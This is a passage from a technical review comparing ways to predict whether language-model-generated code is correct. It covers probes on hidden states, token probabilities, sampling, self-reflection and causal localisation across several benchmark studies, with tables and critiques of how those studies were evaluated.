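| StarCoder2 15B, repair | 36% | 32% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, editing | 56% | 40% | 58% |
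| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, translation | 15% | 12% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, repair | 47% | 29% | 33% |

PtTrust beat the plain probe in every case and token probability in seven of nine cases. The plain probe usually did worse than token probability, which needs no training, so a probe trained on few labels can be a poor choice for unfamiliar tasks.

PtTrust's lead over the plain probe can't be attributed to the sparse autoencoder alone, because PtTrust's first stage also used Java code and thousands of pairs of correct and faulty lines. The plain probe had only the small set of Python labels. Giving it the same pairs would have been a fairer test of the autoencoder.

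Huang, Ma and colleagues also applied the difference of means to the code *z*, subtracting the average for correct lines from the average for faulty ones. In each model, one entry stood out as more active on faulty lines across several tasks and both languages. A single entry is easier to inspect than thousands of overlapping ones, but the autoencoder's training had already moved correct and faulty lines apart, and the difference doesn't show what the entry responds to.

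### Locating a bug from program labels alone

*Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bug Attention Probe, which trains only on whether a function contains a bug, without line labels. The probe adds one attention layer on top of a frozen model's hidden states. This layer gives each token a weight, combines the tokens' hidden states using those weights, and classifies the function as buggy or clean. To classify well, it should learn to put weight on the tokens that reveal the bug.

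After training, the probe adds up the weights within each line:

line score = Σₜ (1/M) Σₘ aₘₜ

Here aₘₜ is the weight that attention head *m*, one of M, gives to token *t*. The line with the highest score is the probe's first guess. Stein and colleagues tested this on eight datasets in Python, Java and C, with bugs ranging from syntax errors to security flaws. The table shows how often the first guess was a faulty line. All three probes read activations from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. GridLoc is an earlier attention probe that Stein and colleagues adapted to this task.

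| Method | Average of eight datasets | Defects4J | Newer Defects4J bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug Attention Probe | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| GridLoc | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Linear probe | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 18% | 25% | 18% |
| Random line | 9% | 14% | 17% |

The newer bugs come from a later version of Defects4J that was not used in training. On these bugs, the linear probe and GridLoc did no better than picking a line at random, and the Bug Attention Probe did only modestly better. On functions of 60 lines or more, all methods were close to random.

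Attention-based methods don't always find the bug. When Stein and colleagues applied another one to the same Llama model, it almost always chose the first line and did worse than chance. The results also may not apply to mistakes made by language models, because the datasets consist of human-written and synthetic test code.

### Ranking lines in programs known to be wrong

Klassert used mistakes made by language models and labeled lines using automatic repairs. Some probes scored each token and gave a line its highest token score, while others read all the hidden states in a line as a sequence. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder than judging whole programs. When Klassert ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong, at least one of the top three lines was faulty in 81% of programs in the best setting.

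This figure should be compared with chance, which is high when a repair changes much of the program. If a share *f* of the lines is faulty, the probability that three randomly chosen lines include at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − f)³. Repairs changed 41.6% of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's failing programs and 17.1% in gpt-oss's, which gives chance levels of about 80% and 43%. The true levels are probably lower, because some programs have only one or two faulty lines and others have many. Even so, a hit rate of 81% would be a large improvement on chance for gpt-oss's programs and a much smaller one for Qwen3-Coder's.

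## Which methods do best on the same code?

The scores in earlier sections are hard to compare because each study used its own programs, models and labels. Gros and Devanbu offer the most direct comparison. They ran five methods on the same programs generated by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and scored every method against the same edit labels.

Each method estimates the probability that a line will stay unedited:

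- Token probability uses the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the line.
- Sampling uses token differencing against five other programs and averages the result over the line.
- Reflection asks the model to state a probability for every line.
- The two probes read the hidden states of Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the larger of which also wrote the Qwen programs.

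### All four benchmarks together

The table gives the Brier skill score (BSS) for lines before and after Platt scaling, along with the AUROC. The programs come from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and a sample of RepoCod.

| Method | GPT-4o, BSS | GPT-4o, AUROC | Qwen, BSS | Qwen, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 → 0.03 | 0.61 | −1.18 → 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Sampling | −0.13 → 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.72 |
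| Reflection | −0.18 → 0.17 | 0.75 | −0.72 → 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Probe, 0.5B | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Probe, 7B | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.83 |

The probes did best for both models, but their lead varied a lot. On GPT-4o's code, the smaller probe was only slightly better than asking GPT-4o itself (0.19 against 0.17). On Qwen's code, both probes had more than twice the skill of the best black-box method. Gros and Devanbu suggest that Qwen's mistakes were more frequent and possibly more obvious.

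Token probability was almost useless for finding lines to edit. Scoring each line by the arithmetic or geometric mean of its token probabilities, instead of the minimum, made essentially no difference after rescaling.

Without rescaling, the black-box methods were mostly worse than always predicting the base rate. Sampling came closest, and its raw score depended on which mean was taken over a line's tokens. Gros and Devanbu write that they use the arithmetic mean, but judging by a separate table, the −0.13 for GPT-4o seems to come from the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean gives 0.03. After rescaling, the two are nearly equal (0.14 and 0.13).

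Reflection also remained poorly calibrated after Platt scaling. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on GPT-4o's lines was 0.11, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for sampling and the probes. A team that uses reflection to skip every line with a stated risk below 10% would therefore face larger errors than the method's BSS suggests.

For single tokens, sampling overtook reflection. After rescaling, sampling had a BSS of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.17 for Qwen, while reflection had 0.11 and 0.04. This makes sense because sampling, unlike reflection, can distinguish between tokens in the same line. The probes still did best for both models.

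### How pooling raises the scores

A method can get part of the skill in these pooled results without knowing anything about the individual program, because some benchmarks need far more editing than others. The share of tokens changed in each benchmark can be estimated from the counts that Gros and Devanbu published. In GPT-4o's RepoCod programs, for example, 65 repairs by a model changed an average of 44.1 tokens each, and 84 comparisons with a reference solution gave an average of 135.4 changed tokens each. That adds up to about 14,200 of 29,000 tokens, or 49%.

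The same calculation gives about 2% for HumanEval+, 17% for MBPP+ and 28% for LiveCodeBench. The overall rate is 30%.

Suppose a forecaster recognises the benchmark and gives every token that benchmark's average edit rate. Let r_d be the edit rate in benchmark *d*, w_d its share of all tokens, and *r* the overall rate. The forecaster's skill score is

BSS = Σ_d w_d (r_d − r)² / (r(1 − r)).

For GPT-4o, this is 0.013 / 0.209, or about 0.06. Qwen's edit rates are about 6%, 16%, 40% and 56%, which gives about 0.08.

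So a forecaster that can't distinguish good programs from bad ones would score higher than token probability on both models' tokens, and higher than reflection on Qwen's. Its score would be more than a third of the smaller probe's 0.14 for GPT-4o. Probes are in a good position to gain this part of the score, because contest solutions look different from functions in large projects, and a probe can learn in training that one kind needs more editing.

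### Results on each benchmark

Gros and Devanbu also scored the methods on each benchmark separately, using that benchmark's own base rate as the reference, so methods got no credit for recognising the benchmark. This test was also harder for the probes because they trained only on the other three benchmarks. Every method still had a Platt correction fitted on labels from the benchmark being scored.

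The table gives the BSS for lines after rescaling.

| Code written by | Benchmark | Token probability | Sampling | Reflection | Probe, 0.5B | Probe, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
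| Qwen | HumanEval+ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | MBPP+ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | LiveCodeBench | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen | RepoCod | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On the same code, the probes no longer did best overall. For GPT-4o's programs, reflection did best on the three benchmarks of self-contained problems, and sampling did best on RepoCod. A probe had the highest score only for Qwen's programs on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, and by no more than 0.02.

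Reflection's 0.36 on HumanEval+ is less reliable than it looks because only 24 of GPT-4o's programs there have any edited tokens, about 215 tokens in all, so a few programs could change the score a lot. GPT-4o may also have seen HumanEval solutions during training, which would help it judge these programs more than new ones. But reflection also did well on MBPP+ for both models, so its strength on short functions probably isn't just luck.

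The probes had no skill on GPT-4o's HumanEval+ programs. Before rescaling, their BSS was −0.47 and −0.42, perhaps because they had learned from benchmarks with much higher edit rates. Rescaling could only bring this up to zero, because the AUROC was just 0.55. (Gros and Devanbu describe RepoCod as the probes' worst benchmark, but their own table shows lower scores for GPT-4o on HumanEval+.)

### Why does the order change on repository code?

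Reflection was the best method on GPT-4o's short functions but showed almost no skill on RepoCod. This reversal matters most because RepoCod is the closest of the four benchmarks to ordinary software work.

Its raw estimates show that GPT-4o's stated confidence fell much too little as the tasks got harder:

| GPT-4o, reflection on lines before rescaling | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
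|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSS | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.98 |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

A developer could use the model's stated probabilities without rescaling for a short exercise. On repository code, they were off by about 49 percentage points on average. Rescaling corrected their overall level but barely improved their predictive skill, because they only weakly separated correct code from incorrect code (AUROC 0.63).

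The prompt may be part of the reason, because the published version has no separate place for the request or the surrounding project. A short exercise often includes its own description in a comment. But whether a function from a large project is correct can depend on conventions in other files, which a model can't check if they aren't in the prompt.

Sampling, by contrast, had its best line-level results on RepoCod for both models. Gros and Devanbu suggest that models learned a lot from public repositories, and that sampling is a good way to reveal what they did and didn't learn about such code. Even without rescaling, sampling's token-level BSS was positive on RepoCod (0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Qwen), while every other training-free method was far below zero.

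The labels may give sampling an unfair advantage over reflection. Most of the edited tokens in GPT-4o's RepoCod programs come from comparisons with a reference solution, so the labels often mark code only because one developer wrote it differently. Sampling will tend to mark the same code when a function can be written in many ways. Reflection would lose points for correctly classifying unusual code as working.

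A score for only the 65 RepoCod programs that a model repaired would help separate these explanations, but Gros and Devanbu do not report one. Without it, sampling's score of 0.19 is good evidence that sampling can predict differences from a reference solution, but weaker evidence that it finds faults.

### Putting the benchmarks back together

The probes did worse on separate benchmarks because recognising the benchmark no longer raised their scores and because they lost training examples from it. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much each reason mattered.

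Combining the results from the separate benchmarks gives the pooled score that a method would have with a different Platt correction for each one. If BSS_d is the method's score on benchmark *d*, the combined score is

BSS = 1 − Σ_d w_d r_d(1 − r_d)(1 − BSS_d) / (r(1 − r)).

The table compares these estimates with the pooled scores for tokens. The probes are still trained only on data from the other three benchmarks.

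| Method | GPT-4o, one correction | GPT-4o, one per benchmark | Qwen, one correction | Qwen, one per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Sampling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Reflection | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Probe, 0.5B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Probe, 7B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If each benchmark had its own Platt correction, sampling would score about 0.18 on GPT-4o's tokens, slightly above the 0.17 of the best probe trained on all four benchmarks. On Qwen's tokens, it would match the smaller probe's 0.21 but not the larger one's 0.25. Fitting these few extra parameters could therefore close much of the gap between sampling and the probes.

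This shows that the pooled ranking depends partly on which methods could be adjusted to the benchmark. It doesn't prove that sampling is as good as a probe, because a probe trained on all four benchmarks might also gain from separate corrections, and the estimates are based on rounded counts.

For the smaller probe on GPT-4o's tokens, the score falls from 0.14 in the pooled test to between 0.00 and 0.06 on the separate benchmarks. Adding back the credit for each benchmark's average brings it to 0.11. So more than half of the apparent drop comes from the change of reference, and the rest probably from the missing training examples.

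### Finding the wrong program or the wrong line

A good score on one benchmark doesn't show that a method can locate a fault, because a method can score well by recognising which programs are wrong and giving every part of them a high edit probability.

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly which of GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench programs fail, but has no idea where the faults are. It gives every token in a passing program an edit probability of 0, and every token in a failing program the average edit rate for failing programs, *f*. If *r* is the rate over all programs, its skill score is

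BSS = (f − r) / (1 − r).

Repairs changed an average of 46% of the tokens in these failing programs, and the overall edit rate is 28%. These figures give a BSS of about 0.25, assuming that repairs change about the same share of tokens in long programs as in short ones. Sampling and reflection tied for the best actual token score on this benchmark, at 0.11.

So a method could more than double the best actual score without locating any faulty lines. This matters to a developer who knows from a failed test that a program is wrong and only wants to know where to look. The relevant measure is an AUROC computed only over pairs of lines from the same failing program, just as within-problem AUROC compares only programs for the same problem. Gros and Devanbu don't report this measure, so their results can't show which method would help that developer most.

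### Was the comparison fair?

The probes had a large advantage in labelled data. In each round of cross-validation, a probe for GPT-4o's code could train on about 1,100 programs with some 120,000 labelled tokens. The black-box methods used labels only to fit the two parameters of a Platt correction. Gros and Devanbu acknowledge that probing needs the most data, but note that a well-funded group could label this many programs by hand.

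For GPT-4o, this difference in training data matters more than the difference between black-box and white-box access, because both probes, like sampling and reflection, used only the text GPT-4o produced. The probes' lead is therefore evidence that training on repaired programs helps, but not that access to GPT-4o's internals helps. A fairer test would also give reflection some labelled examples, which helped GPT-3.5 a lot in Spiess and colleagues' line-completion test.

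Gros and Devanbu also tuned the probes more than the other methods, comparing many probe configurations. They tested reflection with one prompt, and sampling with one temperature and five samples, so a token's confidence under sampling could take only six values. They expect that better prompts or training could make reflection competitive on harder tasks.

A different token-based score might also have done better than the minimum probability. For Qwen3-14B, the entropy score from *Code Is More Than Text* matched the strongest baseline that runs the model several times, with less than a third of the computation. That result is for whole programs and may not apply to individual lines, but it shows that one score's poor performance isn't enough to rule out token probabilities.

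Reading hidden states does not guarantee a good result either. The methods that Rakasi and colleagues compared on small models included a semantic entropy probe, which learns to predict how much sampled answers would disagree rather than whether a program is correct. Its scores correlated only weakly with correctness. Here again, the training labels may matter as much as access to the model's internals.

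The lack of a separate test set may also have inflated the probes' scores, and the published tables give no error ranges. The smaller probe's lead of 0.02 over reflection on GPT-4o's lines could easily be due to noise or tuning. Its lead of 0.18 over sampling on Qwen's lines is probably too large for either to explain, though the extra labels could still account for much of it.

### Results for older models

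Both tested models are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two versions through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026, as the scheduled shutdown date for o4-mini, one of the two models that wrote the repairs.

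This means that after January, nobody will be able to try a better reflection prompt on GPT-4o or draw 50 samples from it instead of five. Anyone can still train a new probe and test it on the same labels, because the programs and repairs are public. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code can also continue, because the model has open weights.

It is also hard to predict how the methods would rank on a stronger model. It might judge its own code better, which would help reflection. It might also make fewer and subtler mistakes, which could make every method less effective, and the probes did have more skill on the weaker model's code. In Campos and colleagues' tests of newer open models, probes also did worse when the benchmark or programming language changed.

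### From code to ordinary text

Gros and Devanbu found that their smaller probe, trained only on code, also had some success detecting errors in ordinary language. Its AUROC on HaluBench was 0.72, though its probabilities were overconfident.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduces HaluBench, a benchmark that tests whether an answer is faithful to a given passage. Each example has a passage, a question and an answer. In one, the passage describes two skyscrapers in New York City, and the unfaithful answer places them in Albany. A false answer still counts as faithful if it agrees with the passage, so the benchmark doesn't test general knowledge.

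Transfer to HaluBench depended on which layer and token the probe read. Probes that read later layers or the preceding token did worse on HaluBench than the middle-layer probe, although some of them did about as well on code. A team that chose its probe by code scores alone could easily have missed this difference.

The probe may have learned something simpler than a general sign of error because of how Ravi and colleagues made the wrong answers. Four of the six source datasets contained no unfaithful answers, so GPT-4o created them by making small changes to correct ones. Any consistent difference in style could help a probe tell GPT-4o's versions from the originals.

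Length is one such difference to check. The probe uses max pooling, so a longer answer will tend to get a higher error probability. If the altered answers were longer on average, the probe could do better than chance without detecting any errors. Scoring the same 1,200 answers by length alone would show how much of the 0.72 length could explain.

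## Do the signals hold on new kinds of code, and what are they detecting?

Teams usually apply a probe to code unlike its training examples, because new projects bring new tasks, libraries and languages. Gros and Devanbu's probes lost most of their skill on a benchmark that was not in their training data. In the broadest test of this problem, Campos and colleagues compared six predictors that don't run the code, changing either the benchmark or the programming language between fitting and testing.

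Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote programs and gave Yes-or-No verdicts on them. To test benchmark shift, Campos and colleagues fitted a predictor on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and tested it on BigCodeBench's library tasks, or the reverse. To test language shift, they used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem used for training in one language was used for testing in another, a safeguard missing from Bui and colleagues' test on a new language. Campos and colleagues repeated each experiment on three splits of the problems and chose layers without looking at the shifted data.

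The six predictors were:

- **P(True):** the probability of Yes. To predict whether a verdict is right, the researchers used the probability of the answer the model gave.
- **Probe:** a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt.
- **LAT (linear artificial tomography):** the main direction of the differences between passing and failing programs for the same problem.
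- **EigenScore:** the spread of the hidden states across several samples.
- **Counterfactual simulation** and the **value probe:** two methods based on causal localisation.

### Copying a value from one run into another

Causal localisation resembles a debugging technique for finding which variable decides a program's output. A programmer runs the program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run then gives the output expected from the second, that variable controls the output.

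A language model has no named variables, and an assessment such as "this program is correct" may be spread over many entries of a hidden state. Campos and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called distributed alignment search to learn which part to copy. It finds six directions, the columns of a matrix R. If h₁ is the hidden state in the first run and h₂ the one in the second, the first run continues from

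h′ = h₁ + R Rᵀ (h₂ − h₁).

This replaces h₁'s components along the six directions with those of h₂ and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. For example, with two-entry vectors and the single direction (1, 0), copying from (−1, 2) into (1, 5) gives (−1, 5).

The search uses only programs that the model judged correctly. It adjusts R until the first run produces the same verdict as the second run. For example, if the model accepted a correct program in the first run and rejected a faulty one in the second, the copied values should change the first answer from Yes to No.

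Counterfactual simulation copies these values from the program under review into 16 fixed runs and averages the resulting probability of Yes or, for verdicts, the probability of the model's own answer. The idea is that only a clear internal verdict will carry over to the other runs. The value probe fits a logistic regression to the six numbers Rᵀh instead of copying values into other runs. Its score for a verdict is |p(Yes) − ½|, so a clear Yes and a clear No both count as trustworthy.

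*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced both methods and tested them on five natural-language tasks. In one task, a model had to judge whether an item's price fell within a range, and the shifted version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. A model that solves the task by comparing the price with both limits should keep answering correctly as long as it still makes those comparisons. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC on shifted data by about 14% over earlier methods.

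In the version for code, Campos and colleagues searched for the model's final verdict on a program rather than the steps that lead to it, because nobody has a comparable step-by-step account of how a model judges a program. Finding what controls the verdict does not necessarily reveal whether the verdict is right.

### Predicting whether a program is correct

The table shows the AUROC for program correctness when the training and test languages were the same and when they differed.

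| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The probe was best on familiar languages but lost most of its lead on new ones. For Qwen3-Coder, LAT and the two causal methods stayed 0.04 to 0.05 ahead of P(True), while the probe's remaining lead of 0.035 was not statistically significant. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than P(True). Causal localisation gave no advantage over the best ordinary method for either model.

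P(True) is almost guaranteed to be stable here because its only fitted part is a temperature and both columns average over the same three test languages. The comparison shows how much performance the other methods lose when their training data no longer match the test data, but not whether P(True) works equally well in every language.

The probe also struggled to beat P(True) after a change of benchmark:

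| Model and test benchmark | P(True) | Probe fitted on the same benchmark | Probe fitted on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.575 |

The probe did worse than the untrained P(True) in three of the four transfers between benchmarks and about equally well in the other, so Campos and colleagues are generous to it when they conclude that predictions of program correctness transfer. The value probe transferred better. When fitted on BigCodeBench, it scored 0.815 on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder, but this only matched P(True).

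P(True) might also improve if the model could reason first. gpt-oss is a reasoning model, but it had to answer immediately. In a smaller test with 498 programs, letting it reason raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.68 to 0.73 and typically took 1,100 tokens per program.

### Predicting whether a verdict is right

Causal localisation did help with a different target, whether the model's own Yes or No was right. The table gives the AUROC for verdicts.

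| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of ±0.021, and it was ahead in all three divisions of the problems. Value probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the result depended on the learned directions, not just on their small number. Copying values between runs gave no improvement over reading them.

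For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. At the layers where copying changed the verdict most often (91% to 95% of cases), the value probe scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than it did with random directions. The search had found what controlled gpt-oss's answer, but this was little help in predicting whether the answer was right.

No trained method predicted verdicts reliably on a new benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder, the scores of all three methods fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 when they were moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

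One likely reason is that the models err in different directions on different benchmarks. The published pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracies imply that gpt-oss's Yes answers are right about 89% of the time on LiveCodeBench and its No answers only 27%. On BigCodeBench, the figures are 59% for Yes and 64% for No. Qwen3-Coder's Yes answers are right only 46% of the time on BigCodeBench and its No answers 74%, while on LiveCodeBench both are right about three quarters of the time.

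A crude rule could exploit this without using the program. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, it would treat every Yes as reliable and every No as unreliable. For Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench, it would do the reverse. The table compares the estimated AUROC of these rules with that of the probe.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Crude rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.81 | 0.83 |
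| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The estimates rely on rates from one of the three divisions. A close match doesn't prove that the probes learned these rules, but it does show that a probe could get such scores, including the failure on the new benchmark, by learning which answer to distrust. This doesn't explain every result. Qwen3-Coder's two answers are about equally reliable on LiveCodeBench, yet the score of a probe fitted there still fell from 0.70 to 0.48 on BigCodeBench.

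The value probe can't apply such a rule directly because its score doesn't distinguish a clear Yes from a clear No. That may be why, for Qwen3-Coder, it scored higher than the ordinary probe after moving from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench (0.695 versus 0.516).

The crude rule of trusting every Yes from gpt-oss would give an average AUROC of about 0.70 over the three languages, as good as the best predictor on new languages (0.69). For Qwen3-Coder, trusting every No would give only about 0.62, well below the value probe's 0.73, so the probe's advantage for this model probably reflects more than the model's general bias.

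### Hard problems or faulty programs?

The AUROCs so far pool programs from different problems, so a method can raise its score partly by identifying hard problems. For program correctness on new languages, the within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81. Given one correct and one faulty program for the same problem, these methods would pick the correct one about 60% of the time.

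Campos and colleagues then compared three versions of the probe. One read the judging prompt, as before, another read the end of the code as the model had generated it, and the third read the last token of the original request, before the model had written any code. The table shows the AUROC when the training and test languages were the same.

| What the probe has seen | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problems | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problems |
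|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Problem and code, during generation | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Problem and code, in the judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well in the pooled test as one also given the code. The problem-only probe can't distinguish between two programs for the same problem, because they share a prompt. (Its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, and small deviations from that presumably come from numerical variation between runs.) A probe can therefore reach a pooled AUROC of 0.89 without access to the program.

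The results for gpt-oss were different. Access to the code raised the probe's pooled AUROC from 0.720 to 0.864, and with a within-problem AUROC of 0.781, the probe could identify many of the faulty programs. On new languages, however, the within-problem AUROC fell to 0.623, so much of what the probe had learned about faulty programs seems to have been language-specific.

### Predictions made before any code exists

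In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40% passed. A probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks.

Hard problems often have long descriptions, so the probe might just measure length. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from the prompt length, then subtracted the prediction:

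new entry = old entry − (a + b · prompt length)

Each entry has its own *a* and *b*. A probe on what was left had an AUROC of 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

This control removes only the linear effect of one feature, and many other features of a problem can show that it is hard. The tasks varied in difficulty, and the study had only one program per task, so it couldn't compare different attempts at the same problem. It therefore shows that the hidden state predicts whether the model will succeed on a task, but it can't separate the task's difficulty from anything specific to the attempt. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have made some failures predictable, since the model could run out of tokens on problems that need long programs.

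A problem's word frequencies, which can be counted without access to the model, are a stronger baseline than its length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) predicted whether at least one of five generated programs would pass on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a prompt-only probe had an AUROC of 0.91, and a classifier that used only word frequencies had 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

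Hidden states can still add information about what is hard for a particular model. On questions from a school mathematics contest, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe predicted gpt-oss's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did.

Reading a little of the answer may not help much either. Bulut used a public collection of 256 answers to each of 128 maths problems. After four tokens of an answer, a probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state, so that difficulty could no longer help, and trained new probes. Their best result in the first 512 tokens was 0.556.

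That small signal came mostly from three problems. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning.

Finished code gives a probe more information. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also removed each problem's average, then read the hidden states of complete programs by Qwen2.5-Coder. The probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.677 on 56 problems from MBPP+, which is good evidence that hidden states contain some information about the individual program. But the probability the model gave its own program did slightly better, at 0.703, even though the probe's best layer was chosen using the test data.

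### Why EigenScore says little about behaviour

If a single program reveals little beyond the problem's difficulty, several samples might reveal more. *INSIDE* proposed EigenScore for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements, in ordinary text. *INSIDE* (2024) measures how far apart the hidden states of several sampled answers lie. As Campos and colleagues applied it to code, with *m* programs and C as the covariance matrix of their final hidden states, the score is

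E = (1/m) log det(C + αI),

where α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A higher score means more spread and, in theory, more uncertainty.

All programs for a problem get the same score, so the researchers used it to predict whether at least half of them would pass. The table compares its AUROC with that of P(True), averaged over the same programs.

| Model and predictor | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Average of three languages |
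|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore | 0.504 | 0.658 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-Coder, P(True) | 0.877 | 0.671 | 0.774 |
| gpt-oss, EigenScore | 0.660 | 0.518 | 0.586 |
| gpt-oss, P(True) | 0.698 | 0.678 | 0.623 |

EigenScore performed close to chance in several cases, and P(True) was never significantly worse. Campos and colleagues conclude that agreement across samples has no consistent advantage over a single reading of the code.

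That conclusion fits EigenScore, but it shouldn't extend to methods that compare what programs do. EigenScore never checks a program's output. Two circular-shift programs that differ only in `>=` and `>` could have very similar hidden states even though one is wrong, while a correct loop and an equivalent list comprehension could have quite different ones. Taking hidden states from the final layer may also be a poor choice, since that layer often gave the worst results in Gros and Devanbu's probes.

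Methods that compare how programs behave have done well in other studies. When Bouchard and colleagues grouped programs by whether a language model judged them equivalent, one resulting score had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Valentin and colleagues ran generated programs and found disagreement on about two thirds of the tasks where a model made errors. These studies used other models and labels, so their figures aren't directly comparable with EigenScore's. A fair test would apply both kinds of method to the same samples.

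### Is there a general direction for correctness?

Some researchers hope to find a single direction in a model's hidden states that separates correct from incorrect code of any kind. An earlier study led by Ribeiro used such directions to pick the correct program from four candidates, and the best accuracy was 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on how researchers construct the direction. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method.

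Taking the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect programs was the only consistently good choice, generally beating principal component analysis on both benchmarks. The best way to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark. With the difference of means and a neutral prompt, averaging over all the code's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65% to 75%, compared with 50% to 64% for the average.

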